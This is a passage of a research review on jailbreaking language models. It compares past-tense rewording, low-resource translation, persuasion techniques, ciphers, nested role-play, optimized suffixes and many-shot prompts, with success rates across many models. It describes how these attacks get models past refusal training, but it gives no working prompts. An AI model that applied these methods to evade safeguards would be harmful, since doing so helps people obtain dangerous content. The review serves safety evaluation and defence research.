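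Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the fix's success confirms mismatched generalization, Wei and colleagues' term for when a model understands inputs that its refusal training didn't cover. The evidence is suggestive, but if the problem were competing objectives, extra refusal examples might also work by making the model favor refusal more.

The results for o1-mini and o1-preview suggest that missing coverage doesn't fully explain the successful attacks. These were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In successful attacks, the summary of those steps often included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model still answered because the question was about history. This looks more like an error in balancing harm against helpfulness than a failure to detect the harm.

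The o1 answers were also less useful to an attacker than one would expect from the success rates. Some, for example, explained in general terms how to write a harmful article without writing one. OpenAI had also put a filter in front of these models, and it blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The rewording therefore got past two defences, although nobody had designed it to beat the filter.

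None of the ten models is current. Andriushchenko and Flammarion presented the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, so developers have had plenty of time to add past-tense examples to their training data. Published re-tests on chat models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find.

The closest test, *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026), was on image generators. It reports success rates of 83% on Google's Nano Banana Pro, 67% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 100% on Stable Diffusion XL, an open model from 2023. However, the attack strengthened the historical framing whenever a model refused and asked for more harmful content whenever it complied, so it involved much more than a change of tense. Elsewhere the paper gives lower averages for the same three models, 62.3% with this adaptation and 33.8% without it. The 33.8% figure comes closest to measuring the change of tense alone, and it suggests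 that the weakness remains in at least some 2026 products. As in the earlier study, future-tense requests succeeded less often than past-tense ones.

### Translation into other languages

To explain why tense matters so much, Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that refusal training in English carries over to other languages because models represent the same idea similarly in all of them, whereas the past and present tenses need different representations. The evidence on languages is more mixed than their argument implies.

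In the first well-known test, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong and colleagues (2023) used a translation program to put harmful English requests into several low-resource languages, which have little training text. They sent the translated requests to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. The attack succeeded on 79% of requests, compared with less than 15% in high-resource languages such as Italian or Mandarin Chinese. The 79% includes every request that worked in at least one of the low-resource languages, so an attacker had several tries at each request. The most successful single language, Zulu, reached 53%.

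That version of GPT-4 is long obsolete, and the gap has since shrunk or vanished on many models. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated MultiJail, a 2023 benchmark, on 13 newer models and collected 81,900 answers in ten languages. Answers were unsafe 24.5% of the time in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% of the time in the high-resource ones, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

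Individual models varied a lot around the average. The table shows how many percentage points higher the unsafe rate was in the low-resource languages for some of the models.

| Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

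Lee and colleagues write that the gap is within one point for all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they report 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. Closing the gap also does not make models safe. Taken together, these models often gave unsafe answers whatever the language, with an unsafe rate of 22% even in high-resource languages.

The large gap for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, fits with a separate check. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that the model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but 35 to the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The paper describes this rate, 9.3% of 375 attempts, as far below the 79% of 2023. That comparison makes the newer model look safer than it should, because the 79% counts a request as a success if it worked in any language. Counted that way, the newer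 figure would be between 11% and 47%, depending on how much the successes in different languages overlapped. The paper also says it can't separate real failures from bad translations or mistakes by the judge, which was itself a small language model.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and read the answers themselves. Translation alone succeeded less than 10% of the time on every model but DeepSeek-V3, which reached 13.0% in Kiswahili and 17.4% in isiZulu. English had the lowest success rate on every model, so a small gap between English and the other languages may remain. However, only 47 prompts had good enough translations, and the differences between languages were not statistically significant.

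Some papers still find a gap. *Minionese* grouped 18 languages into four tiers by how much training text they have, and found that safety fell sharply between the second and third tiers on every model it tested. Its measurements of internal states suggest that the models still had a working refusal mechanism, but that harmful requests in languages with less training text didn't activate it strongly enough. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, also concludes that models are considerably less safe in these languages, though it draws partly on the 2023 results.

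These findings are easier to reconcile if the gap depends on the model and on what the user asks for. The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* offers some support for this. Lee and colleagues used 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety, in English and in professional Korean translation. When they asked directly in one or two plain sentences, five closed models complied less often in Korean than in English, by an average of 4.5 percentage points, while five open models complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points. Four of those open models had shown no gap for low-resource languages on MultiJail. MultiJail classes Korean as a medium-resource language, so the two tests aren't directly comparable, but a model that complies about equally often across languages on one set of requests may not do so on another.

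Some of the extra caution in Korean extended to harmless questions, which some models refused roughly twice as often. A developer can close a language gap by making a model refuse more of everything in that language, but this is a bad tradeoff for the people who speak it.

In the same experiment, Lee and colleagues also tested elaborate versions of the 1,235 tasks, in which experts had used role-play, encoding, emotional appeals and other tactics. Translating these into Korean lowered the average harm score by about 10 points out of 100, while translating the plain requests lowered compliance by less than one point. The experts had refined the elaborate prompts by trial and error on American models, and Lee and colleagues think that translation disturbed the details of wording that made them work. Elaborate prompts may therefore be more brittle than plain ones. In English, however, they were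 much more effective, since models complied with only 9.6% of the plain requests on average.

### Whether translated answers are any use

A model that doesn't refuse a request in Zulu may still not answer it. One small model that Nguyen and colleagues tested mostly translated the questions back into English without answering them.

Larger models do better, but the problem remains. Marx and Dunaiski found that the choice of language affected how often models gave nonsensical or unrelated answers, while its effect on harmful answers was too small to separate from chance. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites earlier work showing that models follow instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources. Weak language skills can make a model both less safe and less useful, and a study that doesn't check the quality of the answers will detect only the drop in safety.

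Translating a jailbreak can make it less effective. When Marx and Dunaiski tested longer conversations that had already worked as jailbreaks in English, the average success rate was 72.7% in English, 62.3% in Kiswahili and 45.7% in isiXhosa. They attribute the lower rates to poor machine translation. When native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation, success rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in three of the four African languages. But success also rose by 15 points when people ran the English conversations, which needed no translation, so much of the gain probably came from having a person who could adapt to the model's replies.

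The 2023 translation result mostly no longer holds for leading closed models. It still partly holds for some open ones, and a fluent speaker would have a better chance than someone pasting in machine translations.

### Persuasion

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven well-studied persuasion techniques that salespeople and fundraisers use on people. The 28,000 test conversations were with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model complied with 72.0% of the prompts that used a technique, compared with 33.3% of matched prompts that didn't.

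*Call Me A Jerk* tested two very mild requests, in which the user asked the model either to insult them or to explain how to synthesize lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. Insulting a user who asks for it harms nobody, so that half of the experiment is better described as a test of obedience to a minor rule than of jailbreaks.

In a more demanding follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In every conversation, the model was asked for help making one of six regulated substances, including a steroid, a stimulant and a sedative. The team ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, technique and prompt type, for a total of 126,000. A model judge scored each answer as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings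 agreed fairly well with those of two people (a correlation of about 0.73).

Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table breaks this down by technique.

| Technique | What the persuasive prompt relied on | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A respected expert is asking | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
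| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Other people commonly do this | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | The person asking is close to the listener | 23% | 45% |

Each technique worked at least slightly on each model, and the effect was statistically significant in 19 of the 21 combinations. In some pairs, the two prompts differed by only a few words. The unity prompts, for example, differed only in who was asking, which makes them a good test of a single change. Compliance nearly doubled with that change.

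Other pairs differed in more than the technique being tested. The commitment prompts added an earlier exchange on a related subject, which gave the model more relevant material as well as a precedent. Without them, the average effect falls from 16 points across all seven techniques to about 12 across the other six. The scarcity prompts put the request in a computer data format, so they weren't ordinary prose.

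The figures in the column without persuasion range from 19% to 57%, even though every row covers the same six substances and the same three models. The prompts in that column also included scene-setting and context, and those supposedly neutral details seem to have mattered more than most of the persuasion. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the techniques by these results because the effects depended heavily on how they wrote each prompt.

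The choice of substances also limits the conclusion. The team first tested a larger set, then picked six from those that the models neither always refused nor always explained. This is a sensible way to detect an effect because compliance can rise or fall. But the selection partly determines the 35% starting point, and the experiment provides little evidence about requests that a model always refuses. Several of the substances have also been ordinary medicines, and making a controlled medicine differs greatly from making a weapon.

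Meincke says in Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* that people can get around protections "with basic persuasion techniques". The data support this for borderline requests, but success rates were much lower in a test of more harmful requests on stronger models.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judges called the answer harmful. One-shot persuasion, with no feedback or second try, succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Claude Fable 5. On Fable 5.1, a later version, it succeeded in 7.63%, and a long automated search that kept refining its prompts did only slightly better, at 8.75%. The models didn't all face the same attempts, so these rates aren't exactly comparable, but Fable 5.1 doesn't seem to have been harder to persuade than Fable 5.

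The search had a much larger advantage against Fable 5, succeeding in 5.02% of attempts, about twelve times the rate for persuasion. Evidently, plain wording can work nearly as well as a more laborious attack against one version of a model but not against another.

### Short text placed in the conversation

Two further studies kept the request itself simple and added short, plain text elsewhere in the conversation. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, Microsoft, 2025) found that this got harmful answers on most of 11 test tasks from nearly every model tested, within five attempts. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, FAR.AI, November 2026) found that one short text, reused without changes, raised that model's harmful compliance from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%.

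### What a single change can prove

A past-tense question uses ordinary words, with no encoding, layers of fiction or unusual length. Such questions jailbroke GPT-4o on the first try for more than half of the 100 requests. Finding the prompts also took little effort, since an old model generated them from a handful of examples. So for GPT-4o and those requests, neither surface complexity nor a long search was necessary.

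The other experiments show the same thing in narrower settings. The persuasion study covers three small models from 2025 and requests that they already answered some of the time. The Kimi result is the most recent and most dramatic, and it can't be explained by weak refusals to begin with, because the model refused almost every direct request.

A plain attack that fails is much weaker evidence about whether jailbreaks need complex prompts than one that succeeds. Past-tense questions never worked on 47 of the 100 requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with 20 tries per request and the more generous GPT-4 judge. Another plain wording might have worked on those 47, or only an elaborate prompt, or no prompt at all. Finding out would require trying obfuscated attacks on the same requests.

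## Experiments with ciphers, nested role-play and optimized suffixes

When plain wording fails, an attacker can disguise the request. The three most closely studied disguises are ciphers, which replace the words of the request; nested role-play, which keeps the words but places them inside layers of fiction; and optimized suffixes, which add machine-generated text after the unchanged request. All three worked on at least some models from 2023. Several experiments also help show whether the strange text itself made the attacks work.

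### Ciphers

As Wei and colleagues' Base64 results suggested, a cipher works only on a model that can read it and, in many versions of the attack, reply in it. A more capable model may therefore be more vulnerable to ciphers.

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, showed this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They sent harmful questions in several codes, along with a few example exchanges. People read 50 answers per code and counted an answer as valid if it sounded natural and addressed the question. The researchers used GPT-4 to label which answers were unsafe, and its labels matched those of human checkers about 96% of the time. The table gives the results for English questions about crime. A dash means the model produced too few valid answers to score.

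| Form of the prompt | Valid, GPT-3.5 | Valid, GPT-4 | Unsafe, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English with examples | 100% | 100% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Reversed alphabet | 0% | 24% | – | – |
| Morse code | 0% | 86% | – | 55.3% |
| Shifted alphabet | 0% | 94% | – | 73.4% |
| Numeric character codes | 48% | 100% | 37.2% | 68.3% |
| Pretended code, in ordinary English | 100% | 96% | 38.2% | 70.9% |

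GPT-4 could use Morse code and the shifted alphabet, but GPT-3.5 gave no valid answers in either, so its poor decoding protected it from these attacks. With numeric codes, GPT-3.5 gave valid answers about half the time, and 37% of all its answers were unsafe. When it could read the code, it was apparently no safer than GPT-4.

For the last row, the researchers kept the pretence that the conversation was in code but left all the text in ordinary English. Surprisingly, this worked about as well on GPT-4 as the best real cipher, while examples without the pretence almost never worked. In Chinese, the pretence scored 53%, against 46% for the best real encoding.

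Yuan and colleagues suggest that language models may have a "secret cipher". A simpler explanation is that pretending to use a cipher gave the model a task that competed with refusing, which would fit Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives. Yuan and colleagues' early study did the most to publicise cipher attacks, but it also found that GPT-4 could be jailbroken without a cipher. The prompt needed no decoding, though it was still fairly elaborate because it included a role and examples.

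Both models are long obsolete, and well-known encodings now do very little against some flagship models. The red-team study that also tested persuasion on Claude models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), applied six fixed transformations to each of 7,826 harmful requests, making 46,956 attempts per model. Only 80 attempts succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). Even if every success involved a different request, the six transformations together worked on only 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5.

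The study's automated search, by contrast, succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of the same requests. The comparison favors the search because it could send many prompts per request, but the fixed transformations almost never succeeded even with six tries each.

Some readable prompts have stopped working, as well as the strange ones. Franco's six transformations included encodings and ciphers, but also two readable prompts, a role-play persona and a request for an encyclopedia article. Similar prompts had worked for Wei and colleagues on GPT-4 in 2023. All six transformations are well known and don't change when the model refuses, and developers have had years to train against them.

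Yuan and colleagues found in 2023 that invented ciphers, which the models could not have seen in training, didn't work. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can learn an arbitrary cipher from the prompt, and that their refusals weaken or disappear when they use it. Encoding also still works on some products. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* reported an attack that made Grok leak user data and got past safety rules in Gemini.

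These results are compatible. A developer can train a model to refuse requests in Base64, but can't list every code someone might invent. Mismatched generalization predicts this gap, but not that encoding will be an efficient attack. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the dialogues from a red-teaming challenge into seven families of technique, and encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate, at 9.4%.

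### Nested role-play

In nested role-play, the user asks for a story whose characters imagine another story, and so on for several levels, with the harmful request somewhere inside. The prompt is elaborate, but every sentence can be ordinary English. Even a small model can follow it because nothing needs decoding, and the prompt is unlikely to have high perplexity.

Li and colleagues introduced DeepInception, the best-known nested role-play attack, in 2023. Nguyen and colleagues re-tested it on the small open models Llama 2 (2023), Vicuna (2023) and Qwen3 (2025). The table compares it with some of the other attacks they tested on 50 harmful requests, as scored by their StrongREJECT-style judge.

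| Attack | Text | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | Plain | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Rewording | Plain | 0% | 64% | 4% |
| Persuasion | Plain | 22% | 100% | 36% |
| Nested fiction | Readable, layered | 30% | 32% | 50% |
| Optimized suffix | Gibberish | 18% | 34% | 28% |

Nested fiction had the highest success rate of all eight attacks on Llama 2 and Qwen3, even though it got only one answer per request, while persuasion got five and rewording up to 25. On Vicuna, nested fiction barely beat the unaltered request, and persuasion worked every time. With only 50 requests per model, small differences could be due to chance, but the gap between 0% and 50% on Qwen3 is far too large for that, so layering clearly helped there.

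The choice of judge affects results even more for fiction than for most attacks. Nested fiction had success rates of 48%, 78% and 72% on the three models when judged by a rule that checks for refusal phrases, but 0% on all three when judged by a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the judges may respond differently to narrative. A character in a story can give real instructions or just mention a plan without explaining it, and a judge has to tell the two apart.

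People who attack models by hand often use fiction. In the challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* describes, 696 dialogues (51%) used impersonation or a fictional scenario. The success rate for this family of techniques fell between those of the least successful of the seven families (9.4%) and the most successful (17.2%). It may be popular more because people think of it easily than because it works well.

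There is little direct evidence on how well nested fiction works against the newest flagship models. Franco's results suggest that a fixed persona works poorly, but the expert-written English prompts that Lee and colleagues tested, which included role-play, did much better than plain requests, though more effort also went into finding them. Whether a story is copied from a template or carefully developed may well matter more than whether the prompt is a story or plain prose.

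### Optimized suffixes

Suffix attacks exploit the same tendency as Wei and colleagues' instruction to begin the reply cooperatively. They replace the instruction with tokens, found by a computer program, that make a cooperative opening more likely when added after the harmful request.

The probability of an opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8, the model produces it 0.4% of the time. A suffix that raises the first probability to 0.9 without changing the others raises the total to 36%. The program tries many small changes to the suffix and keeps those that raise this total. It doesn't select for readable text, so the result is usually gibberish.

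Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known method for optimizing suffixes, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), in 2023. GCG estimates which changes to the suffix are promising using the model's gradients, which are computed from its weights, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. Random search requires less access, because the attacker only needs to see whether a change made the desired opening of the reply more likely. An attacker who can't inspect the target model can find a suffix on an open model and hope it also works on the target.

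Transfer used to work well and now mostly doesn't. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports the following results for GCG suffixes.

| Model | Average over attempts | At least one success within the allowed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3 | 27% | 40% |
| Llama 2 | 24% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 2% |

Optimized suffixes had begun to lose effectiveness by 2024. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that two versions of GCG, a method for optimizing suffixes, worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. They suggested that developers might have trained the newer models against such suffixes.

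If one suffix attack fails, others may still work. Another transferred attack in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* succeeded on 44% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it used all its attempts, but averaged 12% per attempt. The same attack reached 9% on GPT-4o, where GCG had done better. Optimized text is still used against stronger defences. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a machine-optimized prefix as the strongest universal jailbreak then known against deployed safeguards.

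### Suffix search under a limit on strangeness

Suffix attacks produce the strangest text of any common jailbreak, so they are a good way to test whether jailbreaks need strange text. In the cleanest test of this, Boreiko and colleagues set a limit on how odd a prompt could be, rebuilt five attacks to stay under it, and measured how much their success rates fell.

The team applied the limit to every run of eight tokens, using its pair-counting perplexity measure described earlier. The team set the maximum at 38,276, which 99.9% of normal text stays within. The original suffixes were so odd that they almost never worked under the limit.

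The team then restricted each attack to text that would pass. They tested 300 harmful requests on ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and used HarmBench as the judge. The table gives the average success rates.

| Attack | How it works | No limit | Under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Random changes to a suffix, plus a fixed template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Gradient-guided changes to a suffix | 28% | 24% |
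| AutoDAN | Gradual evolution of readable text | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Repeated rewording by another language model | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Suffix built from fairly likely tokens | 10% | 10% |

Random search lost seven percentage points and GCG lost four, so most of the oddity in their usual output was unnecessary. The programs had produced gibberish because they had no constraint against it. With one, they usually found less peculiar text that worked nearly as well.

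But the results count against the idea that fluent attacks are stronger. PAIR, AutoDAN and BEAST are designed to produce natural text, and even under the limit all three did worse than random search and GCG, which searched intensively through slightly odd text. For these models, at least, attacks were strong because of the search rather than the strangeness of its output.

The loss varied between models. Random search's success rate fell the most on Llama 2 7B, from 82% to 63%, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B. Boreiko and colleagues plausibly suggest that the newer model's developers may have trained it against gibberish, which would have pushed the search towards more natural text from the start. They found that even without a limit, the token pairs in suffixes that worked on Llama 3.1 were more common than those in suffixes that worked on Llama 2.

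Staying under the limit took more computation. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, the typical random search needed about 1.5 times as much as before, a modest increase. When the team used Llama 2's own perplexity as the measure instead, the search needed nearly seven times as much and reached the same success rate of 62%. The attacker could therefore reduce a prompt's surface complexity by searching longer.

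The experiment does not fully support the conclusion that odd text is unnecessary. The limit admits 999 in 1,000 normal passages, so a prompt just under it can still be as odd as the strangest normal text. When the team lowered the limit so that only 95% of normal text passed, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. Oddity evidently still helped somewhat, although a filter that rejects one normal text in twenty would be hard to use. The definition of "normal" was also narrow, since the limit rejected 0.3% of the harmful requests in English but 69% of the same requests in Finnish.

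Random search also wrapped every request in a fixed template, which GCG didn't use, so some of random search's large lead may come from the template. The limit excluded very improbable text but didn't restrict length or layered instructions. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of surface complexity was mostly unnecessary, but not that the winning prompts were simple.

PAIR's low score depends on which model rewords the requests, so 13% isn't a general upper limit on the success of fluent attacks. Boreiko and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, and gave every target a system prompt that encouraged safe answers. Souly and colleagues used different attackers, targets and scoring, and found that PAIR and a persuasion attack were the two most effective of 37 methods on average. Franco's version of PAIR, which used a newer attacker model, succeeded in 7.7% of its attempts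 on Claude Opus 4.8.

Finally, the target models were small, and most are now old. The attackers could also see inside them or measure exactly how each change affected them, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial chatbot. The team transferred prompts made under various limits to GPT models and larger open models, and reports that success stayed high on most of them. But nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on flagship models from 2026.

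### Disguised requests and the quality of answers

A model may stop refusing and still give a poor answer. It may decode a cipher wrongly, lose track of the question inside a story, or focus too much on following the prompt's rules. This matters when comparing plain and obfuscated attacks, because an attack that gets useless answers achieves little even if it defeats refusal training.

Souly and colleagues noticed the problem when they tried to reproduce a result from Yong and colleagues, who had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. Yong and colleagues had also printed the beginning of an apparently dangerous answer. When Souly and colleagues ran the attack and read the full answers, they found them mostly empty or incoherent.

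They then hired five people to rate 1,361 answers for how much harmful help each one gave, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the ratings with those of automated judges. The refusal-phrase rule scored answers 0.48 too high on average. Four earlier judges based on language models scored them between 0.15 and 0.35 too high. Two newer judges, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, were almost unbiased.

The phrase rule also ranked jailbreak methods in the wrong order. On GPT-3.5, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so methods that scored higher under the rule tended to score lower with people. The correlation for StrongREJECT's scoring guide was 0.85.

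To find out why, Souly and colleagues tested models' ability to answer separately from their willingness. They applied the 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so any change in the quality of its answers had to come from its ability to handle the altered prompts. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions altered with the same jailbreaks. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers.

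Older success rates for disguised prompts are therefore likely to be too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 90% of requests written in a cipher but garbles two-thirds of those answers. A judge that only looks for refusals would report a 90% success rate, while the attacker would get useful help 30% of the time. If the model answered half of the same requests normally when they were asked plainly, the reported rate would be only 50%, but the attacker would get useful help more often.

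However, low average scores don't make a model safe. The best single method in StrongREJECT's tests averaged 0.74 on GPT-4o, but choosing the best of the 37 methods for each request raised the average to 0.95. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues automated the choice among known jailbreaks and reached an average success rate of up to 97% on 15 open models. They also found that "complex" prompts succeeded more often, but they used the word for requests that take technical expertise to write, not for disguised ones.

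Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss of quality more exactly. Few people can tell whether dangerous instructions would work, so the team made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told or trained Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology, and they rewrote sums for Claude 3.5 Haiku so that the objects being counted were bombs or drugs. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

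$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy}-\text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{normal accuracy}},$$

where jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model didn't refuse.

PAIR caused the largest loss of accuracy, 91% or 92%, on school mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% of these questions right, so losing 91% of that accuracy left it with about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related search attack prevented more than 99% of refusals but lowered accuracy by as much as 26%. Showing the model many examples reduced accuracy very little, and an attack's overall success rate didn't predict how much accuracy the model lost.

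Nikolić and colleagues tested no ciphers, and PAIR produces readable prose, so the loss of quality is not limited to strange text. PAIR probably did so badly because another language model kept rewriting the prompt around the question, and a small change can ruin a calculation. An attack in plain language can also distort its own request, and a gibberish suffix may do less damage because it leaves the question intact.

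In a May 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to harmless biology questions on five Claude models. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. GCG suffixes barely reduced accuracy on any of the models. Complicated ciphers reduced it a lot on weaker models and much less on stronger ones.

Averaged over all the jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with the maximum thinking allowed, lost only 7.7%. Decoding explains much of the difference. In transcripts the team read from three of the models, decoding success correlated with accuracy at 0.79, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Greater capability therefore makes the defender's job harder, because a stronger model can understand more disguised prompts and gives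 better answers to them.

The same data allow a comparison of two kinds of surface complexity, length and perplexity (how improbable the text is). Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to reduce the model's accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69). Once the researchers accounted for length, perplexity did not help predict the loss. The drop in answer quality seems to depend on how much extra text the model has to process rather than on how improbable that text is.

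Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement with capability. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similarly high jailbreak taxes. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two teams tested different attacks. A better model can learn to read a cipher, but it can't recover details that a clumsy rewording has removed. The Claude models were also newer, and the most capable one was allowed to reason before answering.

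Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that few jailbreak prompts preserve a model's capabilities, and found that further training on harmful examples mostly avoids the loss of capability. The claim about prompts is now out of date for the strongest models. Anthropic's researchers advise developers not to count on jailbroken models giving poor answers. With the machine-optimized prefix they tested, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy.

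Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on harder tasks. Across all the Claude models, performance fell by an average of 12% on a test that mostly required recalling facts and 22% on one that required long reasoning. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. A person trying to do serious harm would more often need help with long tasks than with recalling facts. Zhu and colleagues studied only Claude models and used multiple-choice questions for their main results.

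## Experiments with long prompts, repeated attempts and persistence

Some attacks rely on length, repetition or persistence without disguising the request. The attacker gives the model hundreds of examples, sends a request many times, or keeps a conversation going for several turns. Every sentence can be plain and readable, so any complexity comes from the length of the attack or the effort behind it.

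### Many-shot prompts

Language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and then gives one more English word, the model will probably translate it. Many-shot prompts exploit this ability by including a long series of invented examples in which an assistant complies with requests.

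In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested prompts containing many examples on models from 2023, including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Far longer prompts had become possible because the largest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently on tasks that ranged from insulting users to producing violent or deceitful content. On the most harmful requests, the success rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. A classifier judged success by detecting refusals, so these results don't show how useful the answers were.

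The team found a regular relationship between the number of examples, *n*, and the probability *P* that the model gives a particular harmful answer:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

The left side is an average over many requests, and it falls towards zero as the harmful answers become certain. *C* sets the starting point, α sets how quickly the examples take effect, and *K* is a lower limit, however many examples are added.

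Suppose, with invented numbers, that *C* is 8, α is 0.5, *K* is zero and the answer is a single word. The typical probability of the harmful answer is then about 0.03% with one example, 14% with 16, 37% with 64 and 61% with 256. Each time the attacker quadruples the number of examples, the negative log of that probability halves. This power law explains why an attack can seem useless with five examples and reliable with a few hundred.

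Standard safety training made harmful answers less likely when there were few examples, but it did not reduce α. In the invented case, if training doubled *C*, the attacker would need four times as many examples, a modest obstacle when context windows are growing quickly. Training the model on examples of the attack didn't prevent harmful answers either when the prompt was long enough. Schaeffer, one of the co-authors, writes that the team had more success with modifying the prompt, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

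Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks, which suggests that many-shot jailbreaking relies on ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers may find it hard to train the weakness away without damaging an ability their customers want. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from the examples, so greater capability made this attack easier, as it did with cipher attacks.

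An optimized gibberish suffix greatly raised the probability of a harmful answer when the prompt contained no examples, but its effect was much smaller when there were many. The researchers suspect that the suffix stopped working when its position in the prompt changed, so a suffix optimized for long prompts might have done better.

Later tests only partly agree with the 2024 results. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law on Llama 3.1 8B. *PANDAS* (2025) tested open models of about that size and found that adding examples did not consistently help. It suggests that small models may make poor use of long prompts, or that developers may have trained their models against prompts with a particular number of examples. Its refined version of the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B with 64 examples.

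Those models are small, so they are a poor guide to how well many-shot prompts work on today's flagship models. Attackers can now use longer prompts than they could in 2023. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) cites research in which performance on harmless tasks kept improving as prompts grew to a million tokens, about 14 times the length of the longest harmful prompts that Anil and colleagues describe. Developers have also had more than two years to respond to a well-publicised attack.

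Despite their length, the prompts don't take much skill to produce, since Anil and colleagues had a model without refusal training write the examples.

### Repeated attempts

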